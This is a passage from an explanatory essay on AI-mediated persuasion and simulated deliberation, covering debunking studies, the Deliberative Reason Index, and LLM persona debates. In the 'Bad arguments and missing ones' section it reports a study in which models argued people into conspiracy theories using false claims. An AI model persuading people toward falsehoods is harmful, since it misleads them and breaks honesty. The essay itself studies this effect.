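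These are the figures as first reported. The team later found that it had applied its screening rules inconsistently and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. *Science*, which published the study, alerted readers in a notice that Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 748 and 1,346 participants and still show the overall reduction of about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

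The original design shows that the conversations changed beliefs, but people might have been responding to the attention, the model's politeness or its apparent authority. *Just the facts* tested such explanations with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. Belief still fell when the model offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, when it was brief, and when it told people it was trying to change their minds. The effect disappeared only in the version where the model tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence.

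This is close to the test needed to tell whether reasons drove convergence. Different people took part in each version, but the kind of belief and the persuasive aim stayed the same, and the version without evidence had no detectable effect. However, a model told to argue without evidence may also sound vague or incompetent, so the instruction could have changed other things besides the use of evidence. With about 160 people per version, a small effect could also have gone undetected.

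Evidence without a conversation did little either. A team that included Rand ran two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, a tailored conversation lowered belief by about seven points compared with a chat about cats and dogs. The conversation was five to seven times as effective as a sheet of 15 facts with citations, which implies that the sheet lowered belief by little more than one point. So facts seem to work mainly when they address a particular person's reasons. A model that gives 100 residents the same briefing and predicts the same large shift in all of them does not account for this.

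*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* varied the apparent source instead. In an experiment with 955 people, the model's arguments reduced unfounded beliefs even when participants thought the arguments came from a human expert. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people seeing a machine as specially objective. But in Costello and colleagues' original study, people with more trust in generative AI and in institutions changed their minds more. Few people can check a model's claims about steel beams or vaccine trials within eight minutes, so their judgment has to depend partly on whether they trust the source.

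These experiments measured average belief rather than the spread of beliefs, and the two can change differently. In the first experiment of 2024, everyone started above 50, and 27% of the treatment group finished below it. Believers probably disagreed with one another more afterwards, even though many moved closer to people who had never believed. Evidence that reasons change people's beliefs is therefore not enough to show that reasons make those beliefs converge.

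### Beliefs about facts and judgments of value

Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, such as that a council secretly altered the results of a traffic trial. Evidence can count against such claims in a way that it can't count against a value, such as how much weight the hospital cleaners deserve. The size of the effects on conspiracy beliefs is therefore a poor guide to how far values would move.

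Some value judgments rest on factual mistakes, so correcting the mistakes might also change the judgments. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this with 1,224 Americans in *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*. In one version of the experiment, the model only labelled the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, which helps separate the effect of evidence from that of disapproval. After the debunking conversations, belief in the conspiracy theories fell, and people who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably.

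Conversations seem to change an attitude less when no single false claim supports it. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 Americans to a conversation with a model that either encouraged them to take the perspective of undocumented immigrants or was about smartphones. The conversation about immigrants lowered prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for policies favourable to immigrants by 0.14, compared with the one about smartphones. The effects on conspiracy beliefs were roughly six to ten times as large, although the studies differ in too many ways for a close comparison.

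Conversations that change values may also contain little that looks like an argument. In one American field experiment, canvassers reduced exclusionary attitudes towards unauthorised immigrants for at least four months when they and the voters exchanged personal stories without judging each other. Otherwise identical conversations without the exchange had no detectable effect. A story can give someone a reason, as when a resident hears a cleaner describe walking to work at four in the morning and learns something about the charge that a traffic table leaves out. But the story can also change the resident's view by making them like the cleaner, which is not a reason to change the policy.

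The removal design can still be used here. A researcher can give some residents the story with the detail that bears on the charge (no bus runs before five) and others an equally warm story without it. But the researcher has to decide in advance which parts count as considerations, and that decision is much easier to defend for evidence about a plot than for an appeal to sympathy.

### How the Deliberative Reason Index works

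Experiments like these follow individuals, while the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is used to look for signs of shared reasoning in a group's answers before and after deliberation. It is based on the idea that the more similarly people see an issue, the more closely they should agree on what to do about it.

As Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, explain, each participant sorts about 20 to 40 statements from most agree to most disagree. These are the considerations, and they include values and experiences as well as facts. Each participant also ranks a small set of policies, usually fewer than ten. For every pair of people, the researchers then calculate:

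1. the correlation between their answers on the considerations
2. the correlation between their rankings of the policies
3. the distance between the point formed by these two numbers and the diagonal line on which they are equal

The distance equals the difference between the correlations divided by √2. Two pairs of residents show what it captures.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on policies | Distance from the line |
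|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper and retired driver | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Teacher and doctor | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.07 |

The shopkeeper and the driver want nearly the same policies but share almost none of the reasoning behind them, so they lower the group's score. The teacher and the doctor agree on both to a similar degree, so they raise it. The smaller the distance between a pair's agreement on policies and its agreement on reasoning, the higher the score. Each person's score is an average over their pairs, and the group's index combines these individual scores. Most groups score between 0, which is about what random answers produce, and 1.

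The index can rise while agreement on policy falls. Suppose the shopkeeper and the driver both first wanted to scrap the charge, then learned during discussion of a version that exempts pensioners. The driver now ranks that version first and the shopkeeper still ranks it last, a disagreement hidden when both simply wanted the charge scrapped. If their agreement on policies drops from 0.9 to 0.2 while their agreement on considerations stays at 0.1, their distance falls from 0.57 to 0.07, which raises the index.

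Consensus can also form while the index falls. Suppose two other residents' agreement starts at 0.3 on considerations and 0.4 on policies, and the group presses everyone to endorse one policy ranking. Their agreement on policies rises to 1, but their views on the considerations don't change, so their distance grows from 0.07 to 0.49.

A high score therefore doesn't prove that reasoning took place. If a model prior gave every simulated resident the same considerations and policies, every pair would sit at (1, 1), exactly on the line. A developer would have to read the index alongside the spread of opinion and evidence about what changed those opinions.

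### What happened in 19 forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 deliberative forums in Western countries. It rose in 16 of them, and taking part raised it by 0.113 on average, which is substantial on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1.

The rise was much larger in a citizens' jury on the future of a road through Australia's Daintree rainforest. Before the jury met, its 12 members agreed fairly well about the considerations but not about what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this on public campaigning by both sides, which had focused attention on misleading claims. During the deliberation the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49, and the members' policy preferences came to reflect the considerations they already shared. Here the members did converge on policy, apparently by applying common ground they had not been using.

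The design feature most strongly associated with a high index was group building, meaning activities at the start that prepare members to reason together. In the more demanding versions, participants wrote their own rules for the discussion instead of receiving them from a facilitator. The index tended to be lower on complex issues, but strong group building offset this. Extra days did not raise the index. On complex issues, a close link to an actual decision seemed to lower it, perhaps because people began to act strategically. These are mostly comparisons between forums that differed in many other ways, so they don't establish that group building caused the higher index.

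The best comparison comes from a Swedish study, Uppsala Speaks. The index rose in both of its deliberating groups, and rose more in the group that had more group building. It did not rise in a control group that only answered the survey twice. The control group matters because more careful answering alone could raise the index. With five policies to rank, as in the rainforest case, a person who carelessly swaps the first and the last changes their rank correlation with an otherwise identical neighbour from 1 to −0.6. But the control group had only 39 people, so it is weak evidence against this explanation for results from 19 forums.

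A larger worry is that the analysis includes only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated. In one forum, committed climate sceptics left when they realised that their views would not prevail, and the index then improved. That improvement could easily be mistaken for successful reasoning, though part of it came from their departure.

*deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) provides a permutation test of whether a group's score exceeds chance. By default, it shuffles the data 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled versions score at least as high as the real answers. The package can also give the surveys to language models. A score well above chance shows that considerations and policies are related in the group, but not how they became related.

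Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity is unlikely to explain the rises, because a group that pressed its members to agree on policy alone would score lower. They concede that conformity on both considerations and policies would raise the index. But they reply that people who still disagreed about both also moved closer to the line, and that everyone answered in private. Private answers remove the reward for pleasing the group, but they don't rule out that a person sincerely adopted a confident speaker's whole outlook, including the reasons. The movement among people who still disagreed is the better reply, because simple conformity would have reduced their disagreement instead of moving them closer to the line while they still disagreed.

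### Agreement for different reasons

People can reasonably want the same policy for different reasons. A doctor may support the charge because it means fewer children with asthma, and a shopkeeper because her deliveries arrive on time. Rawls's overlapping consensus depends on this kind of agreement. Suppose discussion raises the two people's agreement on policies from 0.2 to 0.8, while their agreement on considerations stays at 0.2. Their distance then grows from 0 to 0.42, so the index counts the discussion as a failure even though it succeeded.

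Defenders of the index can point out that such agreement may be fragile. If the city moves the charging hours so that deliveries no longer benefit, the shopkeeper may withdraw support, though the doctor won't. The survey also covers dozens of considerations, so two people with different main reasons will often share many lesser ones and score well above 0.2. Niemeyer and colleagues want agreement about which considerations matter, which the doctor and the shopkeeper could reach by taking each other's concerns seriously. But the survey records how strongly people endorse each statement, and someone can accept that deliveries are a legitimate concern and still place them near the bottom of her list.

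The index can't separate this kind of agreement from conformity, because both produce pairs that agree on policies and differ on considerations. An experiment could separate them by showing the shopkeeper good evidence that deliveries had not become faster. Her support should fall if faster deliveries were her reason for it, but hardly change if she had only followed her neighbours. A low score is therefore a reason for a developer to examine the pairs responsible, but not enough to dismiss their agreement as artificial.

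### Bad arguments and missing ones

A bad argument can still change people's minds. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,724 Americans who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory. A model argued either for or against the theory, and it persuaded people in both directions. In the debunking studies, removing true claims showed that those claims had caused the change. Removing the model's false claims might well show the same about them. The removal test therefore identifies what changed people's minds, but someone still has to judge whether it was a good reason to change them.

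In the same experiments, participants who saw a correction of the false claims straight after the conversation typically ended up believing the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. Very large changes of belief were also more common when the model argued against a conspiracy than when it argued for one. Instructing the model to use only accurate information weakened its case for conspiracies but not its case against them. So, at least for claims that somebody can check, a developer can filter out false statements and test whether a change in belief lasts after a rebuttal.

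Accurate arguments can also mislead if someone has selected them. Suppose the four reports on the neighbouring city's shops that moved the sceptic from 0.1 to 0.9 came from a set of eight accurate reports, and the other four counted just as strongly against the charge. If he had read all eight, he would have stayed at 0.1. He reasoned correctly from accurate evidence, but whoever chose the reports determined his conclusion. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts the same effect in ordinary discussion, because a group with more supporters will usually produce more arguments in favour.

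Deliberative forums try to prevent this with balanced briefings and advocates from opposing sides. A researcher can also test for it by collecting arguments from supporters, opponents and people with unusual circumstances, then giving each resident a different random selection. If ratings settle near 7 whichever arguments residents read, the choice of briefing doesn't explain the cluster. If residents who read about the missing night bus settle at 5 and the others at 8, the briefing does affect where ratings cluster, and a prediction based on one fixed briefing would have hidden that.

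Random selection can't supply an argument that nobody contributed. If the cleaners never hear about the consultation, every selection will omit their objection, and the ratings will look stable anyway. Equal numbers of arguments on each side don't guarantee balance either, since one side may have better ones. Someone could grade the arguments for quality first, but on a question about how much hardship to accept for cleaner air, the grades would partly reflect the grader's values.

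## Simulated reflection: what language models' own leanings contribute

Researchers can test a language model's predictions the same way they test people's changes of mind. If reasons explain a prediction, a different briefing should change it, and simulated residents who object for different reasons should respond differently. Experiments so far, most of them from 2026, have found little evidence of either effect. Simulated people tend to resemble one another, and they often switch sides even when researchers remove the relevant arguments or the other participants.

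### Predicting slow judgments in 2018

The 2018 project by Evans and colleagues predates models that could play a resident. Volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true, then revised it as they were given more time. For estimation questions, they had 15 seconds, then another 60 and another 180. For politicians' claims, which they could research online, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The dataset contained about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people.

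The team then tried to predict the slow answers with methods like those used to recommend films, which estimate a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The data were a poor test of these methods. The median volunteer answered only five questions, and differences between volunteers were hard to tell from noise, so the algorithms couldn't identify similar volunteers.

The data also showed that extra time doesn't always bring answers together. Many volunteers began near 50% and then became more confident in one direction or the other. A predictor that always pulled slow judgments towards the middle would have been wrong about these volunteers.

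Those algorithms had almost no information about what the questions meant, so they had no leanings to contribute. A language model can produce a plausible answer to any question without any data about the person, and its leanings fill in whatever the data leave open. In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) pursued the older aim by using language models to predict both intuitive and deliberate answers.

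### Personas that resemble one another

Jang and colleagues gave 640 simulated Koreans an age, sex, education, region, occupation and short life story, and had them choose between two policies on each of eight questions from national surveys. On the original questionnaire, GPT-6-sol personas from the same demographic group were far more alike than matched respondents. GPT-4.1-mini personas were even more alike, picking identical answers 51 to 93% of the time.

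With no persona, the share of GPT-6-sol's answers favouring a policy differed from the public's by 41 percentage points on average. Adding sex, age, education and region cut the gap to 30 points, but adding the life stories did not reduce it further, leaving it at 31. The personas predicted differences between demographic groups no better than guessing. In 110 comparisons, they got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties.

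How a question was asked could affect the answer more than which person the model was simulating. Only 12% of GPT-6-sol's personas chose renewable energy when they picked between two statements, but 94% did on the original survey, which had eight options and was scored the way it is for people. A developer measuring a model's prior therefore has to use the same question format that produced the predictions.

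### Discussions without other people

Jang and colleagues then put the personas into rooms of six, usually three on each side. In each of three rounds, every agent read the whole discussion and spoke once. Between rounds, each answered a private survey. Between 35 and 50% of agents changed sides, and on six of the seven questions that could be tested this way, an even split became a clear majority. An observer reading the transcripts might have concluded that the agents had persuaded one another.

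Several variations show how much of the movement came from elsewhere.

| Condition | What the agent has in view | Result for GPT-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Re-asking | The survey again, with no discussion | 16% of answers change, and rooms stay near an even split |
| Sealed monologue | Only its own earlier statements | Rooms end almost where the debates end |
| Debate | Everybody's statements | About half of agents change sides |
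| Debate with a reminder | The same, plus one line in the first round naming its starting side | Almost no agent changes sides |

Re-asking measures how much the answers vary when nothing new happens. The monologue adds the effect of the model's own writing, and the debate adds other agents. On environmental priorities, an average of 5.70 out of six agents finished on the same side in the debates, and the average was the same in the monologues. For five of the six models tested, the two conditions differed by less than half an agent on average. Averages can hide opposite effects in different rooms, so the team also compared rooms one by one. Debates differed from monologues slightly more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. For GPT-6-sol, the extra difference was about a third of an agent, and most of it came from the one question on which its personas were divided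 at the start.

In the monologue, an agent gets no arguments from others, but its own statements might still contain the reason for its later answer, just as a resident can reflect alone and work out that the shops will survive. The comparison therefore shows only that the agents hardly needed one another's arguments to reach their later answers.

In an ordinary debate, the text an agent receives doesn't include its first survey answer. When one line reminded agents of that answer, the share who changed sides fell from 48% to 0 for GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% for the other five models. In a separate run, the researchers assigned agents a side without telling them, and 56% finished on the other side. A "change of mind" in these simulations can therefore mean only that the model's second answer differs from a first answer it could no longer see. Residents remember what they thought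 and why, but a reminder doesn't stop all of them from changing sides, so the added line isn't a realistic substitute for memory either.

### One endpoint from every start

In further runs, Jang and colleagues filled some rooms entirely with supporters of a policy and others entirely with its opponents. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended with similar views whether they began unanimous or balanced. Sometimes most agents in a room ended up holding a view that none of them had started with. On childcare policy, rooms of six GPT-6-luna agents who all started on one side ended with all six on the other.

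Either a decisive reason or a model prior could do this. In the congestion charge example, moving every resident 79% of the way from their first rating to 7.3 would reproduce the mean and spread of the predicted ratings. The neighbouring city's results would have this effect if everyone found them equally convincing, and so would a model's own leaning towards 7.3 on congestion charges. To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to change the reason and see whether the endpoint moves.

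That comparison isn't possible for the policy rooms, because nobody gave the agents a briefing. The same model produced all the arguments and the final answers, so its leanings may have determined which arguments appeared.

Asking the model for its own view doesn't reveal the relevant prior either. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol chose renewable energy over recycling every time, yet its balanced rooms ended with an average of only 1.5 of six agents favoring renewables. Its rooms also went against its no-persona answer on whether to adapt to climate change or speed up the energy transition. In both cases, they ended on the side that most of its personas had chosen in the survey. The rooms followed a leaning that GPT-6-sol has when it plays Korean citizens with life stories, which differs from the view it gives without a persona.

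On five of the seven questions, the real survey result lay outside the range of the rooms' endpoints. This is weaker evidence against the simulations than it seems, because the survey respondents hadn't deliberated. A fair test would compare the endpoints with the views of people who had.

### The Shin-Kori panel

Such people took part in the 2017 South Korean poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from real respondents' survey records, giving each agent the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read a short summary of each side's case, then debated in groups of six. The table shows support for resuming construction, as a percentage of those who chose a side.

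| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The panel barely moved on this measure, so a forecast that nobody would change sides would have missed the panel's final figure by 2.2 points. The best of the six simulated debates missed it by 10 points. A lack of information about the outcome doesn't explain the error, because all six models answered correctly, when asked directly, that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Giving the plant a fictional name, which should keep a model from using its training data about the case, reduced no model's error by more than 2 points.

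The panel's opinions changed a lot even though its line is flat. The share of undecided members fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, so support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. If an undecided answer counts as halfway between the two sides, the variance of opinion rose by nearly half as members made up their minds. Undecided agents also took sides when the survey let them start as undecided, but only 11% of agents started that way with GPT-6-sol, compared with 67% with GPT-6-luna.

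The team also gave each agent the same argument against its current position under different labels. When the label presented the argument as the agent's own previous statement, 93% of GPT-6-sol agents switched sides. With no label, 75% switched, compared with 34% when the argument carried an expert's name and 18% when it carried another participant's. People also give sources different weight, and a resident might sensibly trust a traffic engineer over a stranger, but it is hard to see why an expert's name should more than halve the argument's effect compared with no label. Agents shown the argument as their own may have switched because they took it as information about which side they were on, rather than because it persuaded them.

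These simulations were much simpler than the real event. The panel had a three-day session with expert presentations and questions, while the agents had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. Five facts about a person also leave out most of what shapes their view of nuclear power. The mismatch is evidence against this way of forecasting deliberation, which is roughly what a developer in a hurry would build, but it is weaker evidence against richer simulations.

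### Briefings that moved personas the wrong way

Wali and Tayyab isolated the effect of information by showing simulated voters balanced briefings without any discussion. They based the voters on the profiles of participants in America in One Room and sorted the errors into three kinds. In a reversal, the simulated voters' opinions move in the opposite direction from people's. In an overshoot, they move in the same direction as people's but too far, and in rigidity, they barely change.

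The models failed most clearly on five statements about "those people", meaning the other party's supporters. Overall, GPT-5.1 reversed, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B overshot, and DeepSeek V3 was rigid. The table shows the change in average agreement for the voters and the two models the study examined most closely.

| Statement about "those people" | Voters | GPT-5.1 | Gemini |
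|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They have good reasons, though the other side's are better | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |

The study's estimate that the overshoot is five to seven times the human change is too high. The voters' average change of −0.21 counts increased agreement that opponents have good reasons as added hostility, when it is a friendly answer. With that item's sign reversed, hostility fell by 0.62 for the voters and 1.31 for Gemini, about twice as much.

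The irrelevant articles lowered both models' scores by 0.75, so the mere presence of a text before the question seems to move the answers. If a policy briefing has the same effect, its content contributed a change of about −0.61 for Gemini and +1.25 for GPT-5.1, which would put Gemini's response to the content close to the human average. The subtraction is rough, because the 0.75 includes the friendly statement with its sign unchanged, and the voters' figure isn't adjusted for the control group. It also wouldn't bring Gemini's results on individual statements into line with the voters', since Gemini moved far too much on some statements and hardly at all on the friendly one. Still, the "overshoot" may partly be an effect that any long prompt has on Gemini. Wali and Tayyab did not ask the models the same questions twice with no text in between, which would have given a cleaner baseline.

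The direction of change can also be a poor guide to the accuracy of the final answers. GPT-5.1 started out less hostile than the voters on the first two statements, so becoming more hostile brought it closer to them. Across the five statements, its averages were 1.57 points from the voters' before the briefing and 1.15 afterwards. Gemini moved in the right direction overall but ended up further away, with its distance rising from 0.74 to 1.43 points. A developer who trains only on the final predictions would have got a smaller error on these questions from GPT-5.1, the model that reversed.

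### Whether a stereotype explains the changes

Wali and Tayyab call the underlying fault "self-sycophancy", meaning that the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of working through the briefing. Their main evidence comes from naming the party in the question. GPT-5.1's personas became 0.24 points more hostile when asked about the opposing party, but 1.09 points less hostile when asked about their own. Gemini's personas did the opposite, becoming 0.34 points less hostile towards the opposing party and 0.42 points more hostile towards their own.

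The results show that identity affects the answers, but they are weaker evidence that the models apply a stereotype of the persona. Of the three political groups, GPT-5.1's independents became the most hostile (+0.69, compared with +0.37 for Democrats and +0.41 for Republicans), although independents have no opposing party to resent. Gemini's response also depended little on party. When the researchers swapped the party label and left the other details alone, hostility fell by 1.5 to 1.9 points in every combination. Most of that drop was common to all combinations, which looks more like a model prior than a separate stereotype for each party.

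The question's wording could also explain the fall. When the prompt named the other party, the fall among the Democrats and Republicans simulated by Gemini shrank from about 1.5 points to 0.34. The original prompt didn't say who "those people" were. Voters could tell from the context of the poll, but a model that has just received a page of policy arguments might take the phrase to mean whoever made the arguments it rejects. The briefing would then have changed the meaning of the question as well as the information available.

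Testing a stereotype explanation also requires measuring the stereotype independently of the result. Otherwise, researchers can attribute GPT-5.1's result to hostility to opponents, Gemini's to favouritism towards one's own side, and the next model's to some other stereotype. A researcher could first ask each model how partisans usually respond to balanced information, then check whether its personas behave that way. The study's behavioural evidence, as its authors accept, can't separate stereotype retrieval from associations that the models picked up in training.

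### Good discussion, few perspectives

A developer can't use the quality of a transcript as evidence that its arguments changed any agent's position. Jang and colleagues had two other models score their transcripts for justification, respect and attention to the common good. Monologues scored at least as well as debates on all three. On justification and respect, but not on attention to the common good, rooms where no agent changed sides scored at least as well as rooms where agents did.

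*Can LLMs deliberate?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found the same gap on a larger scale. It covers 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents, with 11 model configurations and topics from 12 citizens' assemblies. The models' discourse quality was statistically indistinguishable from people's (2.94 against 2.98), but their diversity of perspectives was about a third as large (6.5 against 18.8). Instructing agents to follow norms of good deliberation raised the Deliberative Reason Index by 0.029, about a quarter of the average rise in Niemeyer and colleagues' human forums. This gain was not statistically significant after correction for testing many topics, and on ethically complex topics the instructions lowered the index.

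Opinions in those model groups spread out during discussion, whereas in human groups they came together. Since the models still had far fewer perspectives than the humans, much of the variety was probably missing before the discussion began. In Jang and colleagues' rooms, opinions converged instead, and evenly split rooms formed majorities, though the researchers had created those splits by choosing each room's participants. Together, these results suggest checking the spread of simulated opinions before the discussion as well as after it.

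A preliminary comparison of 54 models with 526 human responses in 24 deliberation cases found that people scored higher on the index than most models in most cases, but a few models did about as well. ZDA's *Triage against the Machine*, a project that applies the index to language models, describes human deliberative reasoning as inherently social, because people identify the relevant reasons together before they use them to decide. A model can score well on the index by giving orderly survey answers, without identifying reasons with anyone else.

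### Giving the model longer to think

In both main studies, the models ran without extended reasoning, the private working-out that newer models can produce before they answer. One might therefore object that the studies tested snap judgments rather than reflection.

Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning wouldn't have solved the problem. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 decision scenarios in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant, such as an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. If extra reasoning worked like human reflection, the irrelevant feature should have mattered less as models wrote more, but no model showed this reliably. The test was narrower than intended, though, because GPT-5.1 used about 117 units of text under each of the three limits Kraishan set. A single instruction to repeat the arbitrary number before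 answering reduced its influence in all five scenarios that included one, although with so few scenarios this could be chance (p = 0.057).

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) had eight models write trick questions under explicit rules, explain what was wrong with the ones that failed, and try again. In 97 of the 120 failures that the researchers could classify (81%), the second attempt had the same kind of fault as the first. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but the researchers attribute most of the gain to the chance of getting a valid question on another try.

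These studies undermine the shortcut of having a model think for longer as a resident and treating the result as what the resident would think after reflection. Neither result settles whether models can predict what people would think after reflection, since a pollster can forecast a jury's vote without reasoning as the jury does.

### Where a model prior comes from

Part of the explanation is probably preference tuning, a stage of training in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. In its standard mathematical form, the adjustment rewards preferred answers and charges a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal result is:

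New odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to support or oppose the congestion charge, and 60% of raters prefer the supportive answer. In a reward fitted to their choices, the supportive answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) higher, so the odds of support after training are 1.5^(1/β). With β at 1, the model supports the charge 60% of the time, which matches the raters' division. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and it supports the charge 98% of the time. Training turns a modest majority into a near-certain answer, though no rater asked for uniformity, because it optimizes for the highest-scoring answer and a minority view always scores lower. Actual training stops short of this ideal, so the formula shows the direction of the pressure but can't predict how much variety a particular model loses.

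Preference tuning can't fully explain models' leanings. According to Kraishan's review of earlier work, tuning models to follow instructions has introduced some human-like biases, while others have weakened alongside it. Wali and Tayyab cite work by Pate and colleagues in which models without such tuning also failed to reproduce the way people reason towards conclusions they like. Wali and Tayyab infer from the variety of failures that training choices matter more than a shared architecture. That is plausible, but they didn't compare any model before and after tuning. Even two models from one developer can lean differently. On climate technology, 12% of GPT-6-sol's personas chose renewables, compared with 68% of GPT-6-luna's.

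A role can also affect what a model predicts about other people. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, had models from early 2024 play 40 students facing everyday dilemmas. GPT-4 made the same choice for all 40 students in three of the four dilemmas. When the researchers instead told Claude 3 Opus which option it had chosen, it estimated higher public support for that option. It put support for writing a term paper alone at 60% when told it had chosen to work alone, and at 40% when told it had chosen a group. A predictor playing a supporter of the charge might similarly overestimate how many of her neighbours agree.

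People make a milder version of this mistake. In an experiment reported in *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2026), Americans set limits on how much risk another person could take in a game and forecast what the average player would do. They expected players who had a day to think to take less risk, and so to come slightly closer to what the forecasters considered ideal. A developer who finds a model's predictions sensible may share the model's bias toward predicting that reflection leads to sensible views like one's own.

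### Whether agreement between models confirms a prediction

Agreement among six models from different companies counts as six separate pieces of evidence only if the models err independently. Jang and colleagues' survey results allow a check. On five of the eight policy questions, the personas of all six models erred in the same direction relative to the Korean public's answers. If each model were equally likely to err in either direction, independently of the others, this would happen on about one question in 32.

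A single model was 27.5 points from the public on average, and the mean of all six was still 21 points away. If the models' errors had been unrelated, they would have largely cancelled out and left a gap of about 11. The mean came closest to the public, within 4 points, on climate technology and housing, the two questions on which the models disagreed most. The models nearly agreed on financial support for families, where between 2 and 11% of each model's personas preferred tax benefits to cash, but 56% of the public did.

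The Shin-Kori debates show a similar pattern over time. The gap between the most and least favourable model shrank from 60 points before the models received the information to under 19 after the discussion. Their average distance from the real panel hardly changed, from 17 points to 18. An observer without the panel's results would have seen six models converge after reading balanced arguments, and might reasonably have taken this as a sign that the arguments favoured one answer.

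All six models read the same two summaries, and the one for halting construction may have been more persuasive than the other. The models may also lean the same way because developers train them on much of the same writing. In either case, the sixth model adds little evidence to the first five. GPT-5.1 and Gemini even agreed about the effect of the pasta and chess articles.

### The best case for the predictors

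The models capture some of the differences between groups. On the Shin-Kori question, two groups of respondents, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points in 21 comparisons. The agents put the groups in the right order in 17 to 21 of these, depending on the model. On the other policies, their ordering was close to random. They may have done better on Shin-Kori because those profiles included party support, and Koreans divide along party lines over nuclear power.

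There is also some evidence about how well models predict change. GPT-5.1 reversed the direction of the voters' movement on only 12 of 47 policy questions, and on the other 35 it moved the right way or hardly moved. Its average change on these questions was within 0.04 points of the voters'. This average is weak evidence of accuracy, because rises on some questions cancel falls on others, and a model that predicted no change might do nearly as well. DeliberationBench found that conversations with models shift people in roughly the same direction as deliberative polls, but this finding concerns models' influence on real people rather than their ability to predict change.

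Predictions for individuals have been poor. Wali and Tayyab compared GPT-5.1's personas with the voters they represented on the statements about "those people". When both persona and voter changed position, the average persona moved in the opposite direction from its voter 53% of the time. Some errors were inevitable because much of the change between two surveys is unpredictable noise. But a developer who trains on predictions for named individuals needs those predictions to be accurate individually as well as on average.

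The obvious next step is a digital twin, a simulation built from data about one particular person. The simplest version gives the agent its respondent's first answer. In the Shin-Kori test, this brought every model closer to the panel's final result, and five of the six finished within 8 points of it. The improvement came mostly from agents repeating the answer they were given. Among agents whose own answer after the summaries differed from the respondent's, 88 to 100% ended on the side they had been told was theirs. Such a twin predicts stability well because it has the first answer, but it is little help in predicting who will change or explaining why. It should at least be more accurate than a forecast that nobody changes their answer.

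Other remedies fix one fault but leave or worsen another. Wali and Tayyab showed personas one another's responses, which cut GPT-5.1's reversals from four of the five statements to one but nearly tripled Gemini's overshoot. Describing the persona before the briefing instead of after it, or having the model reason step by step, removed Gemini's reversals but left most of its overshoot. Wali and Tayyab recommend running a small deliberative poll first and scaling the model's predictions to match. A single scaling factor would do little to correct Gemini's results, because Gemini exaggerated the voters' change about eightfold on whether opponents believe untrue things and about twofold on whether they think clearly, and predicted a change in the wrong direction on self-interest.

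Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to collect arguments for people to consider. Over three rounds, the average number of distinct reasons given by a GPT-6-sol agent rose from about two to four, and three quarters of agents gave reasons for both sides. A developer could search such transcripts for objections like the missing night bus and put those objections to real residents. No benchmark yet measures how many of the public's own objections such a search would miss.

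## Recursive training: what feedback loops contribute

So far, each model has made its predictions only once. If a developer trains each new predictor on the previous one's predictions, small losses of variety can build up. Rare views can then disappear even when no model is biased towards any answer.

### How chance removes a view

The simplest feedback loop is repeated random sampling, which doesn't require a language model. Suppose a developer has collected 100 opinions on the congestion charge, including two from people who would never accept it. Each round, the developer draws 100 new opinions at random, giving each view a probability equal to its share of the previous round, and discards the old ones. The next round might contain one such objection, three or none. Once a round contains none, no later round can contain any.

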